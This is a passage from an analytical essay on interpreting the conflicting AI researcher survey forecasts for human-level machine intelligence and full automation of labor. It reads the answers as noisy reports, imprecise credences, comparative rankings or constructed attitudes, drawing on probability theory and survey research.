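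Adamczewski combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, with a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight, and takes the median across respondents. Opinions vary widely, with the middle half of respondents' probabilities for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

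Pooling resembles least squares with equal weights, but it combines different people's answers, whereas Lindley and colleagues reconcile one person's. It also requires that the two questions be about the same event. Adamczewski argues that they are similar enough to count as two framings of one question, so we should in principle expect the same prediction for both. This assumption is stronger than entailment, because entailment allows FAOL to arrive before HLMI.

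To read the pooled curve as an estimate of what researchers believe, we also have to make an assumption about bias. With hundreds of answers to each question, most of the random error has averaged out, so almost all of the remaining gap must come from something else. Giving the questions equal weight is reasonable if people overstate the probability of HLMI about as much as they understate that of FAOL. If only the FAOL answers are biased, pooling them with the accurate HLMI answers makes the estimate worse.

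The pooled date for an 80% chance, 2103, is earlier than the original method's date for either milestone, mainly because Adamczewski uses medians instead of means. The pooled dates are therefore not simply a compromise between the two sets of answers.

Adamczewski defends pooling on the practical grounds that useful results require some aggregation and that the survey's organisers already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also conflict. Anyone who objects in principle to combining answers to different framings should therefore also object to the published HLMI date. This is a fair reply to critics who accept that date, but it only defends the pooled curve as a summary of answers, which could be useful even if no respondent had a credence near it.

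### Measuring the same belief twice

Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a measurement to check it, as a land surveyor would, rarely works for beliefs, because people remember their earlier thoughts and answers. If a researcher writes "15%" twice in ten minutes, we learn little from the second answer about the error in the first.

They suggest asking about related events instead. Someone might give an energy crisis a 70% chance overall, but 50% if effective new solar technology arrives and 80% if it doesn't, and give the technology a 50% chance of arriving. The last three answers imply a 65% chance of a crisis, which serves as a second measurement. Combining it with the direct answer gives 67%. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate has a third of the direct answer's variance, which makes it three times as precise. But the same considerations probably influence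 all of these judgements, and if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, precision rises by only 50%.

Psychologists sometimes repeat their questions. Zhu and colleagues mixed each question in with dozens of others, which makes earlier answers harder to remember. Even then, the errors may not be independent. Castillo and colleagues describe experiments in which people reproduced the length of a sound many times, and their errors depended on both recent and older errors.

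Comparing groups avoids this problem because one respondent's slip doesn't affect another's. The survey averages can therefore rule out random noise as the explanation for the reversal, but they can't show how much noise is in any one person's answer.

### Whether there is a true value to recover

A more basic objection is that the "true" probabilities may not exist, since we can't assume that someone who states incoherent probabilities also has coherent ones. Lindley and colleagues say only that the person has a coherent set "in some sense". They also ask why anyone should allow the respondent to be incoherent but require the investigator to be coherent, especially when the two may be the same person.

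They reply that coherence has to be assumed somewhere, since otherwise the investigator's own judgements would also need reconciling, and so on without end. They think it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person can find and repair inconsistencies when more reflective, perhaps with pencil and paper. They present this as a compromise between assuming that people are coherent and denying it. This makes it plausible that a researcher could reach coherent credences by thinking harder, but the noisy-report reading requires that she already had them when she filled in the form.

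Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, consider whether reflection even has a single right result to reach. They describe an American defence official who needed to estimate the number of Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe. He could multiply the number of installations by the soldiers at each, update a figure from an earlier study, or scale up a reliable count from one part of Poland. The three methods gave him quite different probability distributions.

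One of their proposals is to ask how far each judgement would probably shift with further thought, and to adjust the least stable ones most. If a researcher expects an hour's thought to move her HLMI answer by 5 points and her FAOL answer by 25, most of the correction should be to her FAOL answer. But her final view may depend on where she starts. Suppose she settles on 45% for both milestones after thinking about tasks, and on 20% for both after thinking about occupations. Each result is coherent, and more careful reporting wouldn't remove the difference between them. An investigator who averaged them would get 32.5%, a credence the researcher may never have had.

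## Reading the answers as imprecise credences

A researcher might settle on 45% for both milestones after thinking about tasks, and on 20% for both after thinking about occupations. Her credence may be a range that includes both figures rather than a single number. On this imprecise reading, the wording of a question influences which number she gives from the range, and neither number is an error.

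### Sets of probability functions

If someone has an imprecise credence, it takes a set of probability functions to represent her confidence, instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, in which each function gives the opinions of one member and the whole committee stands for what the person believes. Her lower probability for a proposition A is the smallest value that any function in her set *P* gives it, and her upper probability is the largest:

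L(A) = inf {p(A) : p in P} and U(A) = sup {p(A) : p in P}.

Here "inf" and "sup" mean the minimum and maximum, or the limits the values approach if the set is infinite. The upper and lower probabilities are related by U(A) = 1 − L(not A), because the committee member who is most confident of HLMI is also the least confident that it won't arrive.

A set with only two functions is enough for the worked pair:

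| By 2047 | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Both HLMI and FAOL | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| FAOL only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Each function obeys the laws of probability, so the set is coherent. For both HLMI and FAOL, the researcher's lower probability is 0.15 and her upper probability is 0.50. These ranges don't fully describe her beliefs, because they leave out that both functions assign FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI. Similarly, if someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, her credences in heads and in tails may each range from 0 to 1, but the two add up to 1 in every function in her set.

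The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguishes people who have a definite credence but can't introspect it accurately from people whose confidence is indeterminate. The noisy-report reading suits the first group, since they have a credence that their answers can misreport, and the imprecise reading is about the second.

### Why thin evidence might call for a range

*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against imprecise credences but begins with an example that makes them attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend 54% over 18% or 91% as an onlooker's credence that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't help.

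Levi holds that in such cases a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". James Joyce, who also developed the accuracy argument for coherence, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence" and credits Levi, Richard Jeffrey and Mark Kaplan with recognising this. Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and someone who has never seen it tossed may both say "50%". Their evidence is equally balanced, but only the first person has much of it. A single number can't represent that difference, but a set of values can, by containing only 0.5 for the first person and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

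The evidence about HLMI seems closer to that for the untossed coin. Machines have never taken over all human work, so researchers have no earlier cases to count and have to weigh recent progress in AI against the many jobs that still need people.

Defenders of precise credences reply that how easily a person's credence moves can reflect how much evidence she has. Suppose the second observer starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. One head raises her credence in heads from 50% to 67%. After a hundred evenly split tosses, another head would raise it only to 50.5%. A researcher with a precise but easily moved credence might likewise drop from 50% to 15% after thinking about surgeons, and her answers would look just like those of someone with an imprecise credence.

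We could distinguish the two by offering the researcher a choice between $100 if HLMI arrives by 2047 and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. If her credence in HLMI is exactly 0.3, she will be indifferent, and raising the HLMI prize to $101 will make her prefer it. If her credence ranges from 0.15 to 0.50, the HLMI prize is worth between $15 and $50 to her and the urn is worth $30, so an extra dollar probably won't settle her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements to distinguish being undecided from being indifferent.

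### Two answers from one range

Suppose the researcher's answers are both values from her set. Then U(HLMI) is at least 0.50 and L(FAOL) is at most 0.15. If HLMI entails FAOL, every function in the set makes FAOL at least as likely as HLMI, so

U(FAOL) ≥ U(HLMI) ≥ 0.50 and L(HLMI) ≤ L(FAOL) ≤ 0.15.

Her range for *each* milestone must therefore cover at least 15% to 50%. She isn't open to a Dutch book merely because she wrote both numbers, since neither commits her to a trade. Buying an HLMI ticket at 50 cents would be a bad bet according to some of the functions in her set, and selling a FAOL ticket at 15 cents would be a bad bet according to others.

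Unlike random noise, this reading can account for the gap between the averages, because a question's wording can push everyone's choice in the same direction. It can also accommodate the conflict between formats, but only with a wider range. Someone whose answers matched the 20-year medians (50% and 30% for HLMI in the two formats, and 2% for FAOL) would need a range from 2% to 50% for both milestones.

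A range of credences that is widened to fit each new answer explains very little. A range from 0 to 1 allows answers of 50% and 15%, but it would also have allowed 99% and 1%. So the fact that some range fits the 50% and 15% answers is no evidence that researchers have imprecise credences.

The widest ranges are implausible for another reason. Someone whose credence in HLMI covers everything from 0 to 1 can't learn from ordinary evidence, because updating each function in her set produces another set that covers the same range. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. The published 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is easier to explain if researchers learned from the year's progress. So their ranges, if they have them, probably stop well short of 0 and 1.

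The direction of the gap also needs an explanation. If researchers picked a function from their set at random, and did so in the same way for both questions, the average probability for FAOL would be at least as high as the average for HLMI. In all three surveys, FAOL came out later. Something must lead people to answer from the low end of their range when they read about occupations, or from the high end when they read about machine intelligence. The questions about single occupations that precede FAOL are an obvious possible cause, but they could just as well bias the reports of people with precise credences, so imprecision adds only the claim that neither answer is mistaken.

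A defender might answer that imprecision explains why wording has so much influence. This would be an advantage, because it leads to a prediction. People with wide ranges should respond more to a change of wording than people with narrow ones, and the effect should nearly vanish for events such as coin tosses, about which people have definite views.

Supposing that respondents report a best guess from within their range doesn't help. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) combines precise and imprecise probabilities in one model, and the encyclopedia describes the result as a set with a privileged best guess. But if the best guess is itself a probability function, it can't assign 50% to HLMI and 15% to FAOL. The researcher's best guess would have to change with the question, which brings back the original puzzle.

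Respondents seem to keep to one view while they fill in a form. If they picked a new value from a wide range for every date, many would give a milestone a lower probability for a later year than for an earlier one, but only about 7% did. This suggests that the wording affects which probability function a person settles on at the start, and she then reads all three answers off it. She should therefore answer coherently if she sees the HLMI and FAOL questions together and recognises the entailment.

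### Buying and selling prices

Imprecise credences also have a betting interpretation, under which the worked pair looks much worse. De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a ticket at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory without this assumption. As Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, a person's lower probability is the highest price below which she would always buy a $1 ticket, and her upper probability is the lowest price above which she would always sell one. Someone who would buy an HLMI ticket only below 20 cents, sell only above 70 cents, and do neither in between has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.7.

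Walley sets two conditions on such prices. The first is *avoiding sure loss*. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the payouts of some tickets and L(Xᵢ) the highest price a person would pay for each. Then

sup Σ [Xᵢ − L(Xᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the supremum is over all possible outcomes, so no set of purchases may lose money in every case. Selling a ticket counts as buying its negative. Miranda gives the example of a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black, and another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If the contestant pays €5,000 for the first and €5,500 for the second, he spends €10,500 and can't win more than €10,000.

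The other condition, *coherence*, is stricter than avoiding sure loss. A person's highest buying price for a ticket must be at least the price that her other purchases already commit her to. If she would pay 50 cents for an HLMI ticket, she should pay at least 50 cents for a FAOL ticket, which pays out whenever the HLMI ticket does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions.

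The survey didn't ask for price limits, but each answer could be either kind of limit:

| 50% for HLMI | 15% for FAOL | Avoids sure loss? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest buying price | Lowest selling price | No | No |
| Highest buying price | Highest buying price | Yes | No |
| Lowest selling price | Lowest selling price | Yes | No |
| Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Yes | Yes |

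The first row is the ordinary Dutch book, in which the researcher is certain to lose at least 35 cents. Allowing a gap between buying and selling prices doesn't protect her, because she is willing to make both trades.

Only the last row of the table is coherent, and its limits are exactly those of the two-function set above. But that row applies only if the researcher reported the top of her range for HLMI and the bottom of her range for FAOL, which she was not asked to do.

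### What people say when surveys ask for ranges

The simplest test would be an AI survey that asks each person about one milestone, as before, and then asks for a range. If the imprecise reading is right, many people who answer "50%" for HLMI should give ranges that reach down to about 15%, and many who answer "15%" for FAOL should give ranges that reach up to about 50%. Ranges of 40% to 60% for HLMI and 5% to 20% for FAOL would count against it, because in a coherent set of credences the lower probability for HLMI can't exceed the upper probability for FAOL.

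Most evidence of this kind comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of Americans aged 50 and over. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that its respondents round their probabilities, some much more than others. They proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then treating each answer as an interval. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed answers from 2002 to 2014 and found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. People may round to keep an answer simple or because they have only partial knowledge, so a round number alone isn't a sign of an imprecise credence.

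Rounding also can't reconcile the worked pair. Suppose the researcher rounds so coarsely in the middle of the scale that her "50%" for HLMI could mean anything from 25% to 75%. If her "15%" for FAOL is correct to the nearest 5%, it means at most 17.5%. Her lowest possible credence in HLMI is still 7.5 points above her highest possible credence in FAOL.

In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) let people answer with ranges. Their 2016 survey got usable answers from 1,255 people who had never been diagnosed with dementia. Each person stated their percent chance of developing it, then said whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range. About 49% had precise probabilities, including 14% who had rounded at first, while 47% had imprecise ones. The median range was 20 points wide, but a tenth were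 at least 80 points wide.

The study supports the idea that people have imprecise credences when they have little evidence. Asked for the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance, 42% of people had imprecise probabilities. The share fell to 25% when they imagined knowing that they would never develop dementia, and to 17% when they imagined knowing that they would. More educated respondents were also more likely to have imprecise probabilities, so imprecision may well be common among AI researchers.

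But a single answer was often a poor guide to the range. Of 442 people who first gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that didn't include the number. For half of those people, the number was more than 10 points outside the range. If the range was what they believed, they didn't pick their first answer from it. The follow-up question may instead have made them think again. Among the 78 people who offered a range straight away, more than 90% later gave a number inside it.

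On the imprecise reading, a person's range for FAOL must be at least as wide as the gap between the answers that person would give for HLMI and FAOL. The average gap for 2043 was 22 points, so the average range must be at least that wide. The dementia study offers a rough comparison. Its imprecise respondents' ranges ran on average from 16% to 46%, and if everyone else is counted as having no range, the average width across the sample was about 14 points. AI researchers would therefore need to be considerably less precise about automation than older Americans are about dementia. They might be, since there is little evidence about full automation, but 22 points is enough only if everyone picks the very top of their range for HLMI and the very bottom for FAOL.

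The ranges people state could also depend on wording. If people gave low ranges after reading about occupations and high ones after reading about machine intelligence, a defender might say that they picked each range from a wider set of acceptable ranges. Philosophers face a similar regress when they ask why a set of probabilities should have exact boundaries. A defender who says this about the survey gives up the only direct test of the reading.

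Organisers would also struggle to reward honest ranges. The encyclopedia cites a proof that no single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise credences.

### Whether a rational person can have such credences

The imprecise reading is appealing partly because it implies that the researcher is responding reasonably to thin evidence by having no exact credence. But Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has an exact credence.

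Suppose her credence in HLMI ranges from 0.15 to 0.50. Someone offers to sell her a $1 HLMI ticket for 25 cents, then immediately offers to buy one from her for 35 cents. Some functions in her set favour each trade and others oppose it, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse either one. But if she refuses both, she gives up a sure gain of 10 cents. Elga uses a similar pair of bets to argue that it is irrational to refuse both if you know of both offers in advance and your view of the event doesn't change.

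Elga considers the proposal that acting on an imprecise credence narrows it. If writing "50%" for HLMI removed every credence function with a different value, the researcher would have to give at least 50% for FAOL if asked about it next. Elga objects that a person gains no evidence about the weather by choosing a raincoat. By the same reasoning, writing a number on a form gives the researcher no new evidence about HLMI.

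Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has since acknowledged this. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend rules that allow a person to refuse both. Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people, so even if it is correct, AI researchers could have imprecise credences, though reading their answers this way would then replace one failure of rationality with another.

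The philosopher Roger White raises a different problem, which a version of his example with HLMI makes clear. An oracle knows whether HLMI will arrive by 2047. She writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the other side, covers the marks that distinguish heads from tails, and tosses the coin. It lands with "yes" showing, so it landed heads exactly if HLMI will arrive. The researcher's credence in heads was 0.5 before the toss. For each function *p* in her set it is now

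p(heads given "yes") = 0.5 × p(HLMI) / 0.5 = p(HLMI),

so it ranges from 0.15 to 0.50. If "no" had landed face up, it would range from 0.50 to 0.85. White finds it absurd that seeing the word should make her unsure how confident to be about a fair coin. Defenders reply that the word is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in HLMI is exactly 0.5, and that every function in the set has responded correctly to it.

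This dispute affects how we should interpret stated ranges, though it doesn't undermine the imprecise reading. The researcher's range for heads widened when she learned something, so we can't treat the width of a survey respondent's range as a simple measure of how much evidence they have.

### A decision that needs a 30% chance

Suppose a university can spend $30 million on a programme that will be worth $100 million if HLMI arrives by 2047 and nothing otherwise. If the probability of HLMI is *p*, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

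100p − 30,

which is positive only if *p* is above 30%. For an adviser whose credence ranges from 0.15 to 0.50, the expected gain runs from a loss of $15 million to a profit of $20 million. Some functions in her set recommend the programme and others recommend against it.

Under Levi's rule, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value according to at least one function in the set. Funding and refusing both meet this condition. Levi adds conditions that depend on the person's values, but on the probabilities alone, the adviser may do either.

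A more cautious rule compares the options by their lowest expected values. The programme's lowest value is a loss of $15 million and refusing costs nothing, so the adviser should refuse. She should also refuse a $70 million programme that pays $100 million if HLMI *doesn't* arrive, since its lowest expected value is a loss of $20 million, so refusing the first programme doesn't mean that she considers HLMI unlikely. The version of the rule by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, which Elga discusses, counts only the functions that a person considers reliable enough. If the adviser dismissed every function that gave HLMI less than 35%, the original programme's lowest value would be a profit of $5 million and she should fund it.

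Under the midpoint rule, she should act as if her credence were 32.5%, the same figure that least squares produced on the noisy-report reading. The expected gain is then $2.5 million, so she should fund the programme. Elga objects that evidence too thin to justify an exact credence is also too thin to justify an exact price. A small change in her range would also reverse the recommendation. If the bottom were 9% instead of 15%, the midpoint would be 29.5% and she should refuse under the same rule.

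The three rules agree whenever the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the programme cost $10 million, the threshold would be only a 10% chance of HLMI, and the adviser could recommend the programme without deciding where her credence should fall between 15% and 50%.

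## Reading the answers as comparisons or as attitudes

Even a range of credences has upper and lower bounds, and a researcher may have nothing that definite to report. She might be more confident of HLMI by 2047 than of FAOL by then, without having a number for either. Or she might have no opinion about dates and want to convey that human-level AI is hard but not hopeless. In both cases she writes "50%" and "15%" only because the form requires numbers.

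### Confidence without numbers

Comparative confidence is being more, less or equally confident in one proposition than in another. The philosopher Jason Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, gives the example of a travel agent who can't say how many people will visit Hawaii or Acapulco this year but still expects more of them to visit Hawaii. De Finetti proposed five axioms for such rankings:

- Nontriviality: a certain truth is more probable than a contradiction.
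- Nonnegativity: every proposition is at least as probable as a contradiction.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as probable as B, and B is at least as probable as C, then A is at least as probable as C.
- Totality: of any two propositions, one is at least as probable as the other.
- Quasi-additivity: if C is incompatible with both A and B, then A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C".

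De Finetti conjectured that some probability function fits every ranking that obeys these axioms. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with an example that works for a race between five horses. Suppose a bettor thinks *d* is more likely to win than "*a* or *c*", "*b* or *c*" more likely than "*a* or *d*", and "*a* or *e*" more likely than "*c* or *d*". Adding up the three inequalities and cancelling gives

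p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d).

Yet the axioms allow her to rank "*a*, *c* or *d*" above "*b* or *e*", and no probabilities can match the resulting set of rankings. In 1964 Dana Scott ruled out such sets by replacing transitivity and quasi-additivity with a stronger axiom. Under this axiom, if two lists of propositions are certain to contain equally many truths, nobody may rank every item on one list at least as high as its counterpart on the other and at least one item strictly higher.

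A ranking that satisfies Scott's axioms fits at least one probability function, but it can fit very different ones. Suppose a researcher thinks that by 2047 "neither milestone" is more likely than FAOL, and that "both" is more likely than "FAOL only". Probabilities of 30% for HLMI and 45% for FAOL fit her ranking, and so do 2% and 3%. Her ranking shows only that her probability for HLMI is between 0 and 50%.

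More comparisons would narrow down her probability for HLMI. Suppose she is more confident of HLMI than of drawing a red ball from an urn with 29 red balls out of 100, but less confident of it than of drawing one from an urn with 31. Her probability is then between 29% and 31%. On what Konek calls measurement-theoretic accounts, a credence is a number that measures a ranking, much as metres measure length. On these accounts, someone with enough comparisons therefore has a credence. The comparative reading adds something new only if researchers' rankings are too sparse to determine a credence.

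### The ranking the axioms forbid

Dropping the numbers doesn't remove the conflict between HLMI and FAOL. By nonnegativity, "FAOL without HLMI" is at least as probable as a contradiction. Both are incompatible with HLMI, so by quasi-additivity we can add HLMI to each side. If HLMI entails FAOL, then FAOL is at least as probable as HLMI, and a researcher who ranks HLMI higher has an incoherent ranking.

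That ranking is also one of the most stable features of the answers. HLMI came earlier than FAOL in all three surveys, and in 2023 it did so in both question formats. If we ignore the numbers and keep only what stays the same across formats, we therefore keep the incoherent ranking.

Reading the answers as claims about which milestone comes sooner makes the problem worse. If HLMI entails FAOL, "HLMI will arrive before FAOL" can't be true, so a researcher who believes it believes something impossible.

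The defender can reply that respondents ranked only the events in their own version of the questionnaire. This means giving up totality, which Konek thinks people often violate anyway. He has no opinion about whether copper is more likely to cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than nickel is to cost over £3, and he isn't equally confident of the two either. A researcher who has never compared HLMI with FAOL may be in the same position.

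The aggregate ranking in the FAOL version makes sense. The dates for the four named occupations all come before the date for FAOL, as they must if FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable. The HLMI version is slightly odder. Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent about four narrower tasks, and the aggregate date for HLMI is earlier than the date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. This isn't strictly incoherent, since machines could outperform human mathematicians without solving a problem that no human had solved.

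Restricting the rankings this way removes the contradiction, but then we can learn nothing from the survey about whether researchers consider HLMI or FAOL more likely.

### Whether both formats give the same order

If researchers have a definite ranking and only their numbers are arbitrary, the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats should put tasks in the same order. The 2016 answers that Zhang and colleagues tabulate provide a test. They cover 20 narrow tasks, with between 10 and 29 answers per task in each format. These are some of the medians:

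| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game | 4 | 90% |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 25% |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 10 | 70% |
| Write a bestselling novel | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% |
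| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 50 | 5% |

Respondents expected the history essay before the transcription in one format and well after it in the other. Across all 20 tasks, the rank correlation between the formats is about 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Much of that agreement comes from the novel and the two mathematics tasks, which rank last in both formats. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.38.

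Chance could easily have changed the order of the other tasks, because the samples are small and eight tasks share a median of 10 years. The results fit a coarse ranking in which researchers distinguish remote tasks from nearer ones but have no settled order among the nearer ones. The 2023 survey collected about 250 answers for each of 39 tasks, so its data would allow a better test.

Such a ranking could still be useful if it matched the order in which machines reached the milestones. But it is far too coarse to determine a credence in HLMI by 2047.

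### Hard but not hopeless

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander suggests that a date may express an attitude. He starts from Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is distant enough that nobody asks which current research will get us there, but near enough not to suggest an insurmountable obstacle, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Alexander calls 30 years "a great guess" for someone who has no idea and wants to signal that AI is far off but possible.

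If a timeline answer expresses an attitude, the speaker should give the same number of years whenever the question is asked. Someone who uses "six years" to convey that a problem is hard and that they support the people working on it will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Someone with a settled belief about the date and no new evidence would give the same year both times.

Alexander compared the median dates for 32 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Over those six years, the dates moved later by a median of three years, about halfway between the two predictions. The mean shift was only about one year, because three dates moved much earlier.

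The changes include two clusters that can't be seen from the median. Nine dates moved by a year or less, and ten moved later by five or six years. Much of this pattern comes from people answering in round numbers. Eight dates moved from 2026 to 2027 because the median wait fell from ten years to five. Another five moved later by exactly six years because the median wait stayed at five or ten years. In 2022, 22 of the 32 median waits were exactly five or ten years. People who answer in such large steps can't move a date by two or three years, so rounding may produce some of what looks like signalling.

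Even a forecast that always stays the same distance away can come from coherent credences. Suppose someone thinks that, as long as HLMI hasn't arrived, it has a 2.3% chance of arriving within the next year. Her 50% date is about 30 years away. If HLMI hasn't arrived six years later, her 50% date is still about 30 years away, just as a run of tails doesn't shorten the expected wait for a coin to land heads. Disappointing progress would also give people a reason to move their dates back.

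Milestones that had already been reached are better evidence for signalling. A computer program beat top poker players in 2019, and the judges Alexander consulted agreed that it met the survey's poker milestone. In 2022 the median respondent still put that milestone five years away. This fits the idea that people choose a number of years to match how hard a task sounds. But someone who hadn't heard of the poker result could have sincerely given the same answer.

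The dates for HLMI and FAOL don't fit a constant distance. Alexander acknowledges that the 2016 waits, 45 and 122 years, were not the 30 years of Platt's law. They didn't stay the same either:

| Milestone | 2016 date | 2022 date if the wait stayed the same | Actual 2022 date | 2023 date if the wait stayed the same | Actual 2023 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2067 | 2060 | 2068 | 2047 |
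| FAOL | 2138 | 2144 | 2164 | 2145 | 2116 |

Researchers' attitudes may have changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but a change in their beliefs would also explain the earlier dates they gave in 2023.

The attitude could be a general enthusiasm for AI. If so, people who give early dates for HLMI should also give early dates for narrower tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked for this correlation in their 2019 survey and found none that was statistically significant. The result is evidence against general enthusiasm, but it also counts somewhat against the view that researchers have well-connected beliefs about AI progress.

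Different attitudes to the two questions could still explain the conflict between the HLMI and FAOL answers. "Machine intelligence" may prompt respondents to express confidence in their field, while "full automation of labor" may make them think of mass unemployment. The organisers could test this by swapping the two labels and leaving the definitions unchanged. If the dates changed with the labels, respondents would be reacting to the labels and not just to the events defined.

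### Answers made up for the survey

Alexander also offers a simpler explanation, that many respondents had no view until someone asked. He cites a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". He doubts that anyone was confused about whether the words meant the same thing. People without a clear opinion made one up, and the friendlier word influenced it. Survey researchers call this a constructed answer.

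The classic evidence comes from Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, which used a national panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, although 10 in 20 would have done so by guessing. Suppose a proportion *r* have fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a mental coin. Then

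r + (1 − r)/2 = 13/20,

so *r* is 0.3, and seven people in ten have no real opinion on the question. Converse called such empty answers "non-attitudes".

People might also switch sides because they change their minds. Converse used the third interview to distinguish changes of mind from guesses. If everyone who switched between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. This model, with only fixed opinions and pure guesses, could fit the data. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply based on the same panel, rejects the conclusion that only 20 to 30 per cent of the public have true attitudes. It argues that people's answers can vary over time without being random or showing that they lack an attitude.

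John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) takes a position between these two. It uses interviews from 1987 in which Americans answered policy questions and said what came to mind as they considered them. Zaller and Feldman concluded that most people have conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones are most accessible at the time. For the AI survey, this would mean that a researcher has real thoughts about both rapid progress and jobs that are hard to automate, but has never combined them into one forecast. Her answer would depend on which of them the question brought to mind.

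Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that people often say "50" as in "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. Such answers would raise the average for an event that people otherwise considered unlikely.

Answers of "50%" from respondents without a view can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If respondents with a view gave HLMI by 2043 the same average probability as FAOL, 12.3%, and the rest wrote "50%", about 59% of all respondents would have to write "50%" to bring the average up to the actual 34.7%. The median answer would then be 50%, but it was 30%. The 2016 task forecasts also suggest that many respondents used "50%" to mean an even chance. Five tasks had a median answer of exactly 50% within ten years. For three of them, when the question instead asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was exactly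 ten.

Respondents to the 2023 survey had little time to work out a forecast. Grace and colleagues estimated that the median participant would take 16 minutes to complete the survey. Participants faced an average of six or seven forecasting questions, each requiring three answers, along with questions on other topics. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would be developed.

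Given that figure, many respondents probably constructed their answers, but "a great deal" was the highest option, and people who chose a lower one may still have had a view. On another question, 56% of 671 respondents said they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. This suggests that they had views, unless they constructed that answer too.

Grace and colleagues mention a much larger effect of wording among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. The organisers think that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible to such effects.

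### When a constructed answer expresses a credence

Even if respondents constructed every answer during the survey, some answers could sincerely report credences. Someone who has never considered the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice can work out that it is one in six, and from then on she has a credence of 1/6. A researcher might likewise combine what she knows about recent progress and about difficult jobs, and become 50% confident of HLMI by 2047 while taking the survey.

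The attitude reading also leaves some room for credences. A researcher who sincerely conveys that HLMI is "hard but not hopeless" presumably doesn't think it is impossible or certain to arrive next year. An interpreter who judges her by everything she says and does could use this to attribute a rough degree of confidence to her, but not one precise enough to distinguish 50% from 35%.

A retest is one way to tell whether the researcher formed a new credence or made up a number to suit the wording. If she formed a credence, she should give a similar answer a few weeks later, even if the question comes in the other format or after different questions. Otherwise, her answer should change with the wording again.

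The closest thing to a retest so far is the small panel that Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies and matched 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. Each person got the original HLMI question in the same format as before. These were the median answers:

| Format | Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 17, 47 and 97 | 20, 40 and 100 |
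| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 2%, 10% and 22% | 1%, 4% and 10% |

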